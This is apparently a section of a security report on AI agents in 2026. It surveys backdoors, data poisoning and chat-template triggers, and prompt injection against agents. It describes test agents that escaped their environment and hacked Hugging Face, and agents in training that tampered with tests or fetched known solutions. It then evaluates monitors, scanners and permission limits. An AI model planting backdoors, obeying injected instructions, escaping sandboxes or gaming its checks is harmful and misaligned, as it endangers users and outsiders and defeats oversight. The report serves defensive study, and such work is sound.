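These tests do not count as deployment for estimating how often a customer's agent would attack an outsider, because the tasks, prompts and safeguards were too different. The label matters much less for deciding what precautions a developer owes to other people, since Hugging Face lost control of its servers regardless of whether OpenAI had released the model. OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage, so a rule that applied only after release would never have covered it. A better rule would require precautions whenever an agent could reach somebody else's systems, including by breaking out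 of its test environment.

Courts and regulators may have to settle the same question. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI*. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly in December, according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting. But some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests outside the EU's AI Act, The Next Web reports in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*.

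## Poisoning and backdoors found outside the laboratory

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got in by uploading malicious datasets. Matsuoka explains that a feature of one file format let the agents read files on the company's servers, and a flaw in how the servers handled templates then let them run code. This was ordinary hacking rather than data poisoning, because the damage came from the software that processed the datasets and didn't require anyone to train a model on them.

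Many reports of real-world poisoning turn out to describe something else. No public case is known to meet all three conditions for a complete case: someone deliberately alters a model or its training data, the alteration changes the model's behaviour, and that change causes an agent to do harm. Several cases meet some of these conditions.

### Text that may have changed a model

In early 2025, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator claimed in *Poison in the Pipeline* that public text had already poisoned a released model, DeepSeek's R1. They described a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) that told R1 to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and then to liberate itself. Because the prompt worked without an internet connection and Pliny had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub, they concluded that R1 had learned those jailbreaks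 in training.

Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator inferred from R1's behaviour that it had trained on Pliny's GitHub collection, without examining DeepSeek's training data. R1 might have known about Pliny from other websites, or played the part that the prompt described. Repeating the prompt with an invented name would be a useful check. If R1 still dropped its restrictions, the collection would probably not be the reason. Even if R1 trained on the collection, Figueroa and Pliny give no evidence that Pliny published it to change future models.

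Anthropic had a clearer case with an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4. Published transcripts from AI alignment research affected the snapshot's behaviour. This was an accident, like the spread of goblins through OpenAI's models, but it shows that text published for another purpose can change a leading developer's model. The developer can also establish the cause much more easily than an outsider, because it has both the training data and the model.

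In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's model wrote worse code when a prompt contained politically sensitive words. The effect resembles a backdoor, with the words as the trigger and the faulty code as the payload, but nobody has shown that anyone intended it. It might instead be a side effect of training the model to avoid certain subjects, much as the fine-tuned models in earlier experiments misbehaved in response to cues that nobody had chosen. Outsiders can measure the effect by changing the words in a prompt, but that doesn't reveal why the model learned it.

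Attackers have tried to poison systems simpler than agents. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* lists at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's spam filter between November 2017 and early 2018. A filter that learns from its users' reports is an easy target because anyone with an account can supply false labels. General statements that poisoning "has happened" are weak evidence about agents, partly because they also cover these simpler systems. ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems by the research organisation MITRE, marks the poisoning of training data as "Realized" and the poisoning of a model itself as "Demonstrated", a lower label.

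### Retrieval mistaken for training

In February 2026, a technology journalist spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater in his profession, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier on Security, 2026), which quotes his account, treats this as an attack on training data.

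The speed makes it very unlikely that the chatbots learned the text in training. Developers take months to collect new text, train a model on it and release the result. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator mention a prediction that planted text would take about six months to appear in a model's behaviour. But a chatbot with web search can find a new page as soon as a search engine lists it. The journalist later added a line saying the article was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously. They could respond to such an edit only if they were reading the page itself. A commenter on Schneier on Security also pointed to retrieval, based on a similar experiment of his own.

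To tell whether a false claim came from retrieval or from the model's training, a tester can ask the same question with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, it came from retrieval, and correcting or removing the page will fix the problem. If it remains, the model has probably learned it, and the claim will persist even after the page is gone.

Propaganda sites aimed at AI training data raise the same difficulty. A chatbot that repeats one of their claims may have learned it in training or may have looked it up online. The difference affects what an AI company has to repair, how long the influence lasts, and whether it reaches agents without web access.

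Some people openly want to corrupt training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* covers activists who hope to make such models useless, and the "Poison Fountain" campaign has a similar aim. Nobody has shown that they have changed a released model. To do so, they would need to get their text through the filters that removed most of the planted comments in the crawling experiments.

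### Malicious files that contain no backdoored behaviour

In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer reported that the top-trending repository on Hugging Face contained malware. According to Vectra AI, the repository's loader, which is supposed to prepare the model for use, downloaded and ran software that steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but Claw Times reported that most of the accounts behind the likes appeared to be fake and that the download count may also have been inflated.

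The attack didn't depend on anything a model had learned. People ran a program because they were promised a model, and the program carried out the attack. It would have worked just as well with no model in the repository. Vectra AI nonetheless calls this "artifact poisoning" and cites it as evidence that data poisoning is no longer theoretical.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a supposed version of Meta's Llama model that the security company JFrog found in November. Instead of weights, its files contained a program that steals credentials. An AI agent had built the program, which ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and published the agent's keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded another model with no weights. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of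 a real victim.

Such files are common. JFrog counted 495 malicious models on Hugging Face in 2025, according to Vectra AI, and The Next Web (2026) reported hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for sharing agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, and sometimes code, for a particular job. These counts are good evidence that criminals use model repositories to reach victims, but not that any of those criminals trained a model to misbehave.

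### A trigger in the chat template

The closest known case to a backdoored agent in public circulation became known in late November 2026 and involved GGUF files, a common format for models that people run on their own computers. Each file contains a model's weights and a chat template, a small program that converts the conversation into the text the model receives. An attacker can change the template to add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

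Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

One account, timdedid, published three models aimed at agents. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the phrase "What is" in a user's message triggers the template to add a fake system directive, which tells the agent to download a script and run it out of sight. The payload works only if the harness gives the agent access to PowerShell, a Windows command line.

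The other account, Mir2k, had published two models with a Windows trojan attached to the end of each file, in a part that the software that runs models never reads. The templates were harmless at first, but four days after creating the repositories, the attacker changed both so that the model would begin every reply with a PowerShell command. If a user pasted the command into PowerShell, it would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

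The timdedid models have most of the features of a backdoor. Somebody deliberately published them, they respond to a trigger, and the payload is a harmful action by an agent. But the hidden instruction is stored in the template rather than the weights, so it is in effect a prompt injection from inside the model file. Düzgün offers a tool that removes the instruction by rebuilding the file with a clean template and the same weights. This would not remove a backdoor stored in the weights.

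The harm is also much less certain than the word "victims" in the title suggests. The five models had 2,428 downloads, and Düzgün points out that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of them. Anyone who downloaded one before the attacker changed the templates received the trojan but no instruction to start it. The timdedid models account for the other 482. No agent is confirmed to have run the script in those models, and nobody recovered the second stage of that attack.

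Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found a copy of a timdedid model still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models. The copy had 173 downloads, and its hash matched the malicious file's.

### Attacks that turned clean agents against their users

Attackers have also reached agents without tampering with a model. In July 2025, somebody used a poorly restricted access token to add an instruction to the official Amazon Q extension, a coding agent for a popular editor, telling it to delete local files and cloud resources. Matsuoka recounts that Amazon distributed the altered version to users and that the attack failed only because of a syntax error.

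A month later, attackers compromised Nx, a widely used set of programming tools. Their malware looked for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q agents on each victim's computer and tried to make them search for sensitive files, using options that bypass the usual permission requests. The agents had no backdoor, but the malware could use them as tools because they were already installed and had access.

In May 2026, malware in about 323 software packages added a command to the settings of the coding agent Claude Code. The command stole credentials again at the start of each session. Clearing the conversation or replacing the model would not have removed it, because the harness stored it in a settings file. Matsuoka treats the case as proof that attackers already use agents' settings to stay on a machine.

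The table grades the main cases. "Altered" refers only to training data or weights.

| Case | Altered | Deliberate | Change in behaviour | Harmful action by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of DeepSeek's R1 | Claimed, not shown | Not shown | Yes, cause uncertain | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4 snapshot | Training data | No | Yes | None reported |
| Sensitive words and DeepSeek's code | Unknown | Not shown | Yes | None reported |
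| Gmail's spam filter | Attempted | Yes | Not reported | No agent involved |
| Hot-dog contest | No, almost certainly retrieval | Yes | Only in what chatbots looked up | None |
| Trending repository | No | Yes | No | None, a loader ran the malware |
| Mir2k models | No, template and added file | Yes | Yes, in every reply | None, a user had to run the command |
| timdedid models | No, template | Yes | After a trigger | None confirmed |
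| Amazon Q extension | No, added instruction | Yes | Failed | None |
| Nx tools | No | Yes | No | Malware tried to use agents to find files |

None of the attacks on agents changed training data or weights, although such changes have been proven in other cases.

### The missing cases

Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no incident in which an implant lay dormant across many agents, was triggered, and caused large-scale destruction. A backdoor could seriously harm one company without meeting that standard, but he also found no case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in the weights of a released model. He presents both findings as limited to the evidence he reviewed, not as proof that no such case exists.

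The malicious templates came to light after that date and don't change either finding. They confirm that somebody distributed a hidden rule meant to turn agents against their users, but not that any agent obeyed it. Microsoft has also published a way to plant a backdoor by changing fewer than 10 of a model's neurons, without retraining. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company had not seen attackers use it. That statement covers only this technique.

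### Whether attackers have easier options

One explanation for the missing cases is that attackers don't need backdoors. An attacker who relies on a rare trigger still has to get it in front of the agent, for example in an email. Anyone who can do that can usually send a complete instruction instead, without poisoning anything months earlier. A backdoor is worth the effort only if the agent would ignore the instruction, a filter would catch it, or the victim would supply the trigger without the attacker's help.

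Many agents have been easy to manipulate through prompt injection. In a CAISI test that Matsuoka cites, agents running a 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 tried to steal credentials in 37% of the relevant runs and to download or run malware in 49%. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 averaged 4% for each behavior.

Cyber Security News describes campaigns on ClawHub in which attackers hide instructions in skill files, which agents then read and carry out. Matsuoka discusses a study of 98,380 public skills in which researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 627, and attributed more than half of those to a single attacker.

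The timdedid models are stronger evidence of what attackers prefer, because the attacker had already done the hardest part of distributing a backdoor by getting people to download a model from Hugging Face. The attacker could also have trained a backdoor into the weights, which Paxton-Fear's experiment suggests can take few resources. But a template needs no training, produces exactly the text the attacker wrote, and is easy to change later.

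Attackers may not always prefer prompt injection to backdoors. If newer models keep getting better at resisting hostile instructions, prompt injection will become less rewarding relative to backdoors. Attackers may also turn to weights once repositories start checking every template. Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* points out that anyone who reads a template can find the added instructions. Nobody can read a rule in the weights in the same way.

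### Whether backdoors go unnoticed

That difference also supports the opposite explanation, that the known cases may involve templates and ordinary malware because investigators know how to find those. Düzgün looked for suspicious templates and hidden data in files, so the scan could find only attacks of those kinds and would have missed a backdoor in a model's weights.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that backdoored models are inherently hard to detect. Banerjee argues that nobody hears about the most successful sabotage, because victims don't want to publicise a breach and attackers gain nothing by announcing it. Nobody seems to track how often data poisoning occurs. Vectra AI looked for a figure in several large industry surveys and found none.

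Suppose that 20 backdoored models are in circulation and that investigators have the same independent chance d of exposing each one. The chance that all 20 remain hidden is

(1 − d)^20.

If d, the chance of detecting each model, is 1%, the chance of finding none of the 20 is about 82%, so we should expect to find no cases. If d is 50%, that chance is about one in a million, and finding none would be strong evidence that the 20 models don't exist. The absence of known cases therefore means little until somebody measures d.

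Poor detection is a better explanation for missing reports of some attacks than of others. A backdoor that wiped thousands of users' files would be hard to miss, even if investigators at first blamed something else. A backdoor that is triggered by a particular company's name and sends out a single document could easily go unnoticed. Even if the company noticed the leak, it might blame prompt injection.

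### What would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from an audit with a known detection rate. Auditors could take the most popular modified models on Hugging Face and compare each one's weights with those of the original. Beforehand, other researchers would secretly add some harmless backdoored models to the sample. If the auditors caught most of the planted models and found no other backdoors, backdoors would probably be rare among popular models. Finding no others would be only weak evidence of this if the auditors had missed most of the planted ones.

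Incident investigations could also help if companies kept a copy of the exact model, memory and harness involved. Investigators could then replay the harmful run, changing one part at a time. If the behaviour stopped only when they replaced the weights, they would have good evidence that it came from the weights, which is the kind of case that is missing. They would still have to show that somebody had planted it.

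Attackers' own mistakes are another source of evidence, because they can expose methods that no scanner looks for. The agent that leaked its keys in November also revealed what it was running on and its database password. If leaks and seized computers kept revealing tools for editing templates and stealing passwords, but no training data for backdoors, that would suggest attackers do prefer the easier methods. Even one collection of poisoned agent recordings, with a list of models trained on them, would be strong evidence that backdoors had gone unnoticed.

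For now, the better explanation for ordinary criminals' behavior is that they have easier options. Their methods are visible in hundreds of cases, and they chose a template even when they controlled the whole model. We can infer little from this evidence about a patient attacker with a single target, such as an intelligence service, which would have more reason to go to the trouble of putting a backdoor in the weights and would take more care to keep it out of the public record.

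## How well defences have worked when tested

Developers can improve the checks on an agent's work, clean its training data, inspect its weights or limit what it can do. Better checks mainly help against gaming, while cleaner data and weight inspection mainly help against poisoning. Limiting what the agent can do helps against both, because it needs its tools to do damage directly, whatever made it misbehave.

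### Better checks

Hidden tests catch some gaming, but in earlier experiments they also rejected honest programs and missed some shortcuts. Alibaba's Qwen team argues in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) that every kind of check has a weakness. Tests are easy to run and fairly hard to fool, but they cover only a small part of what the user wants. A language model judge can consider more of it, but a stronger model can learn to exploit the judge. Expert reviewers understand the goal and are hard to fool, but a model makes too many attempts in training for them to review.

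The team saw judges fail this way when it trained models to build web pages. Judges that read the code and looked at screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models wrote more and more of it. A judge that clicked through each page in a browser avoided this exploit.

For bug-repair tasks, the team had already cleaned the project histories and blocked network access for tasks that didn't need it, but agents still looked for existing solutions. Runs that retrieved one passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all runs, so training would tend to reinforce this behaviour. Runs that tampered with the testing software passed only 41% of the time, perhaps because agents tampered mostly when they were already failing.

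The team then added a monitor that read the full record of each run during training. It checked for known shortcuts, such as opening the original repair, and reduced the reward for runs that used them. After each stage of training, another agent reviewed a sample of runs, and the team updated the monitor's list with any new shortcuts that kept appearing. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

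| Share of runs | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Used a shortcut that the monitor recognises | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed with such a shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who saw only the last row would think that the monitor had made the model worse.

Using the same monitor to train the model and to measure the result weakens this test. A run counts as clean if the monitor finds nothing, so if the model learned shortcuts that the monitor misses, those runs would appear in the third row as honest work. A better test would have people read a random sample of the clean runs.

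The team concludes that no fixed check stays effective as models improve, so developers must keep improving their checks. In the run without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while honest performance fell, which supports the claim that fixed checks lose effectiveness. It is still unknown whether developers can keep up with much stronger models.

Mathematical proof is a stronger check than testing because it covers every input. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), agents wrote security software and proved that it met its specification, at roughly a twentieth to a fortieth of the usual cost. But one agent swapped two fields in the calculation of an encryption key. Every proof still succeeded, and the mistake appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted data with OpenSSH, a widely used secure-connection program. Another agent bypassed a weak check and reported success.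 *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (2026) warns that an agent may also change the specification to get the result it wants. A proof therefore helps against gaming only if the agent can't edit the specification and the specification matches what the user meant.

Checking also costs money. In a preliminary study reported in *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step of a coding agent's work raised the total cost to 2.32 times the original, and the agent solved 76.0% of its tasks. When only the last 4% or so of steps were checked, the cost was 1.29 times the original and the agent solved 76.6%. Checking only the last steps is good value for the quality of the final program, but it happens too late to stop a harmful command partway through the task.

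### Filtering the training data

A data filter can remove most of the poison and still fail. If an attacker gets n poisoned documents as far as the filter and needs k of them to get through, the filter must catch more than

1 − k/n

of them. With k = 250, as in the gibberish experiment, the filter has to catch more than half of 500 documents, 90% of 2,500 or 99% of 25,000. An attacker who can cheaply produce more documents can make up for a better filter.

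The developer also doesn't know k, because it depends on the attack. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured k for a backdoored coding agent. When the system date is in 2026, the agent carries out the user's request and also uploads the user's credentials to the attacker. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, with different numbers of poisoned and clean conversations. Training never installed the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples and often did with 1,000 or more. The share of poisoned examples did not predict whether the backdoor was installed.

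Near that threshold, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same data finished with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A developer who trained one model on suspect data and found no backdoor could get a different result from the next run.

Adding clean data helped to hide the attack without diluting it. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models produced the payload on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. A filter that removed some of the poisoned examples but left more than the threshold could therefore make the backdoor harder to notice.

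Developers can filter web text strictly because they lose little by discarding 1% of harmless pages. Recorded agent runs are scarcer, so discarding clean ones is a greater loss. In the earlier experiments, guardrail models either missed most of the poison in these recordings or flagged many clean ones. Searching for known payloads would also miss poisoned data that doesn't contain them.

Provenance records state where each item came from, so a developer can exclude unknown contributors or, after an attack, find everything that one contributor supplied, without having to recognise the poison. Matsuoka recommends similar records for a finished agent, covering the model, adapters, chat template, tools and approved memory, and would treat any change to these as a new release. He also recommends recording the origin and author of each memory entry. These recommendations are untested. Even a trusted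 contributor can pass on poison unknowingly, for example by recording an agent on a website that an attacker controls.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* tested defences from before, during and after fine-tuning against attacks from the same three stages, and found that a defence for one stage rarely worked against attacks from the others. A company that downloads a model can't rely on the publisher's data filter, and cleaning its own data won't remove a backdoor that is already in the weights.

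### Scanning the weights

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the payload. The research paper behind it is called *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner relies on three properties that the researchers found in backdoored models:

- The model tends to memorise its poisoned examples. If it receives only the markers that normally frame a conversation, it may reproduce parts of them, including the trigger.
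- A trigger draws the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and makes its output much more predictable.
- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

The scanner collects text that the model has memorised, selects fragments that stand out, and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. It has to run the model but doesn't have to train it. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

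Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When the payload was insecure code, which varies between requests, the scanner recovered a working trigger for most but not all of six models.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. The result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, and even a rate of 1% would produce about 33,000 false alarms across the 3.3 million model repositories on Hugging Face. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so customers can't use it on a model they reach only through a company's servers. Microsoft says the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences.

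A later test suggests that the scanner could miss a backdoor if the model has memorised little of its poisoned data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on their own backdoor, which responded to a prompt's meaning instead of a fixed phrase. They found only weak evidence of memorisation, which the scanner's first step depends on.

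One method trains a second, trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger, because the trusted model has not learned the hidden behaviour. Researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with 1 for putting the most relevant groups first. The ranking scored 0.78 for a backdoor that responded to obsessive Harry Potter fans, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with a fixed trigger phrase, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

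These scores may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain them. But the method doesn't depend on how the behaviour got into the model. The researchers also report detecting reward hacking in a model that Golechha and colleagues had trained to game coding tests, so this is one of the few detectors tried on both threats.

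Defenders can also look for a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* compares a suspect model with the model it came from and measures how strongly the changes in the weights act on each token. It compares the results with those from several clean fine-tuned models, because any fine-tuning strengthens some of the same tokens. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. The method recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models.

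The defence did much worse against attackers who knew about it. When the researcher trained backdoors to evade its measurement, the defence recovered none of them, and the most effective evasion left the backdoor working every time. The paper also cites a detector of poisoned adapters whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Guessing would score 0.5.

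Theory gives reasons to expect defences both to succeed and to fail. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to someone who has all the weights, but they assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Kaneko argues that poisoned data can plant only a rule that training can learn, and that an auditor with the weights could reconstruct such a rule.

Finding a trigger is also easier than removing the backdoor. The attack still worked 97% of the time after every weight that the "Quartz ledger" method reads was restored to its original value. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of models that switch language after a trigger, found that the internal features that detect the trigger do not necessarily control the switch, although suppressing certain other features stopped it. A company that finds a backdoor would usually do better to replace the model than try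 to repair it.

Pallakonda and colleagues found a simpler way to test for their own backdoor by making the model's choices more random. One model then uploaded credentials in 1.28% of requests without the trigger, so about 230 requests would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one upload. A version that the attacker had trained further did so in 0.66% of requests, so the same chance would require about 450. The tester must still be able to recognise the upload as malicious. Standard benchmarks, including safety benchmarks, did not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones.

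### Limiting and screening actions

Matsuoka argues that limiting an agent's actions is more dependable than inspecting its model, because a permission check outside the model only has to decide whether to allow a particular action, while an auditor has to work out whether the weights contain a harmful rule. Even an agent with a perfectly hidden backdoor cannot delete a file it has no permission to change. The same limit also holds against specification gaming and prompt injection.

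Isolation worked better than written warnings in at least one direct comparison. In AgentWorm, an experiment that Matsuoka describes, a single hostile message made an agent save the attacker's instructions, act on them and pass them to other agents. The most specific written warning reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. Running the agent in a temporary workspace, where it could not change its permanent settings, reduced complete infections to zero. Blocking only the harmful command was not enough, because the agent could still keep the instructions and pass them on. None of the 82 public configurations examined had the temporary workspace switched on.

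AgentWorm tested prompt injection, but its result should also apply to backdoors and specification gaming wherever the harm depends on the same permission. An isolated environment can still be insecure. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face through a flaw in a software store that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

If an agent needs a dangerous tool, the harness can screen each call before carrying it out. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a two-stage version of this screening. A small classifier checks every call, and a language model then reviews the conversation around the most suspicious ones to judge whether the user's request justifies them. The table shows the results for about 10,000 calls.

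| Screening | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 0.004 seconds |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 0.52 seconds |
| Classifier and GPT-5 nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1.99 seconds |

The 100% in the first column comes from a narrow test, in which every malicious call was the same upload to the same address. The researchers say that other payloads are a separate question. They also did not test the defence against specification gaming. The second stage seems suitable for that, since a request to repair a program rarely justifies deleting a test. But telling a legitimate change to a test from an exploit would be harder than spotting an upload to an unfamiliar address.

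At a false alarm rate of 1.73%, an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls for one request would set off three or four false alarms. If the harness stops each time to ask the user, people may start to approve calls without reading them.

Human confirmation has the same weakness, and these experiments did not measure how well people do it. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to review calls at first, then switch to automatic approval as the agent keeps producing good work. Their agent made the malicious upload call alongside the one the user wanted at least 95% of the time, and under normal settings its replies never mentioned the upload. Asking for confirmation only before rare and serious steps would produce fewer requests, and the user needs to see the actual command, not the agent's description of it.

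Stricter designs have greater drawbacks. CaMeL, a system that Matsuoka discusses, keeps untrusted data from deciding what the agent does and restricts where data can go. It completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents working under attack, with its security guarantee in place. It might have failed some of the remaining tasks even without these restrictions. Somebody also has to write the permission rules. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the control and the designers have correctly decided which inputs to trust.

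Defences that depend on recognising hostile text or behaviour deserve more suspicion than fixed permissions. Matsuoka cites a study by Nasr and colleagues of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, many of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to the defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The screening in *SilentCall* has not been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

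A permission system cannot prevent harm that an agent can do with only the permissions its job requires. A coding agent must be able to write code, so only checking the code it writes can catch special-casing or a hidden security flaw.

### Which combinations block every route

Matsuoka uses cut sets to work out which combinations of defences are enough. A cut set is a group of conditions such that preventing all of them blocks every route to the harm. It is minimal if leaving out any one condition would reopen a route.

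Suppose a company runs the same coding agent on 200 laptops, and an attacker wants the agents to delete the company's files. In Matsuoka's model, there are three routes:

- The attacker plants a rule in the model before the company installs it, then sends the trigger to all the agents.
- The attacker plants the rule in a memory that the agents share, then sends the trigger.
- The attacker infects one agent, which passes the attack to the others.

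The table shows which routes are left open by different controls, assuming that each control works perfectly.

| Controls | Altered model | Poisoned memory | Spread between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the model before installing it | Blocked | Open | Open |
| Keep triggers from reaching the agents | Blocked | Blocked | Open |
| Keep triggers out and stop agents from infecting one another | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
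| Check the model, control what enters memory and stop agents from infecting one another | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Refuse large deletions through a control outside the model | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

A single control is enough in the last row because all three routes end with the same action. Backups that the agents can't reach would also be enough, since the company could restore its files. They wouldn't help if the payload leaked passwords instead, because the attacker would still have them.

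Controls are imperfect, and some are easier to enforce than others. Keeping triggers out requires recognising them, which is hard when a trigger can be an ordinary phrase. By contrast, a storage system can block large deletions regardless of why the agent requested them. This limit must be enforced outside the model, because a backdoored model could violate a written rule against deleting files.

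The first four rows of the table offer no reliable protection against specification gaming, because there is no planted rule to find and no attacker's trigger to keep out. The control on deletions and the backups still work. Matsuoka similarly argues that checking where a model came from may not reveal that it behaves harmfully when its goals conflict, but that limited permissions and protected backups still restrict the damage.

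### Official guidance since January 2026

In its January request, NIST asked how mature the available controls were, how to restrict an agent's environment and how to undo its unwanted actions. It said some organisations already followed least privilege, the practice of giving an agent only the permissions it needs.

In May 2026, NIST published *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, report AI 800-5). Respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage adoption. They thought established security principles still applied but needed adapting to agents. They wanted the government to publish advice on implementation, help organisations share information and promote standards.

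The request named both specification gaming and data poisoning, but the report's abstract mentions neither. The report also summarises other people's views, so it doesn't recommend specific defences to developers. The later incident guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA is more practical, because its separate category for "instructed" actions gives investigators a reason to find the cause before choosing a repair.
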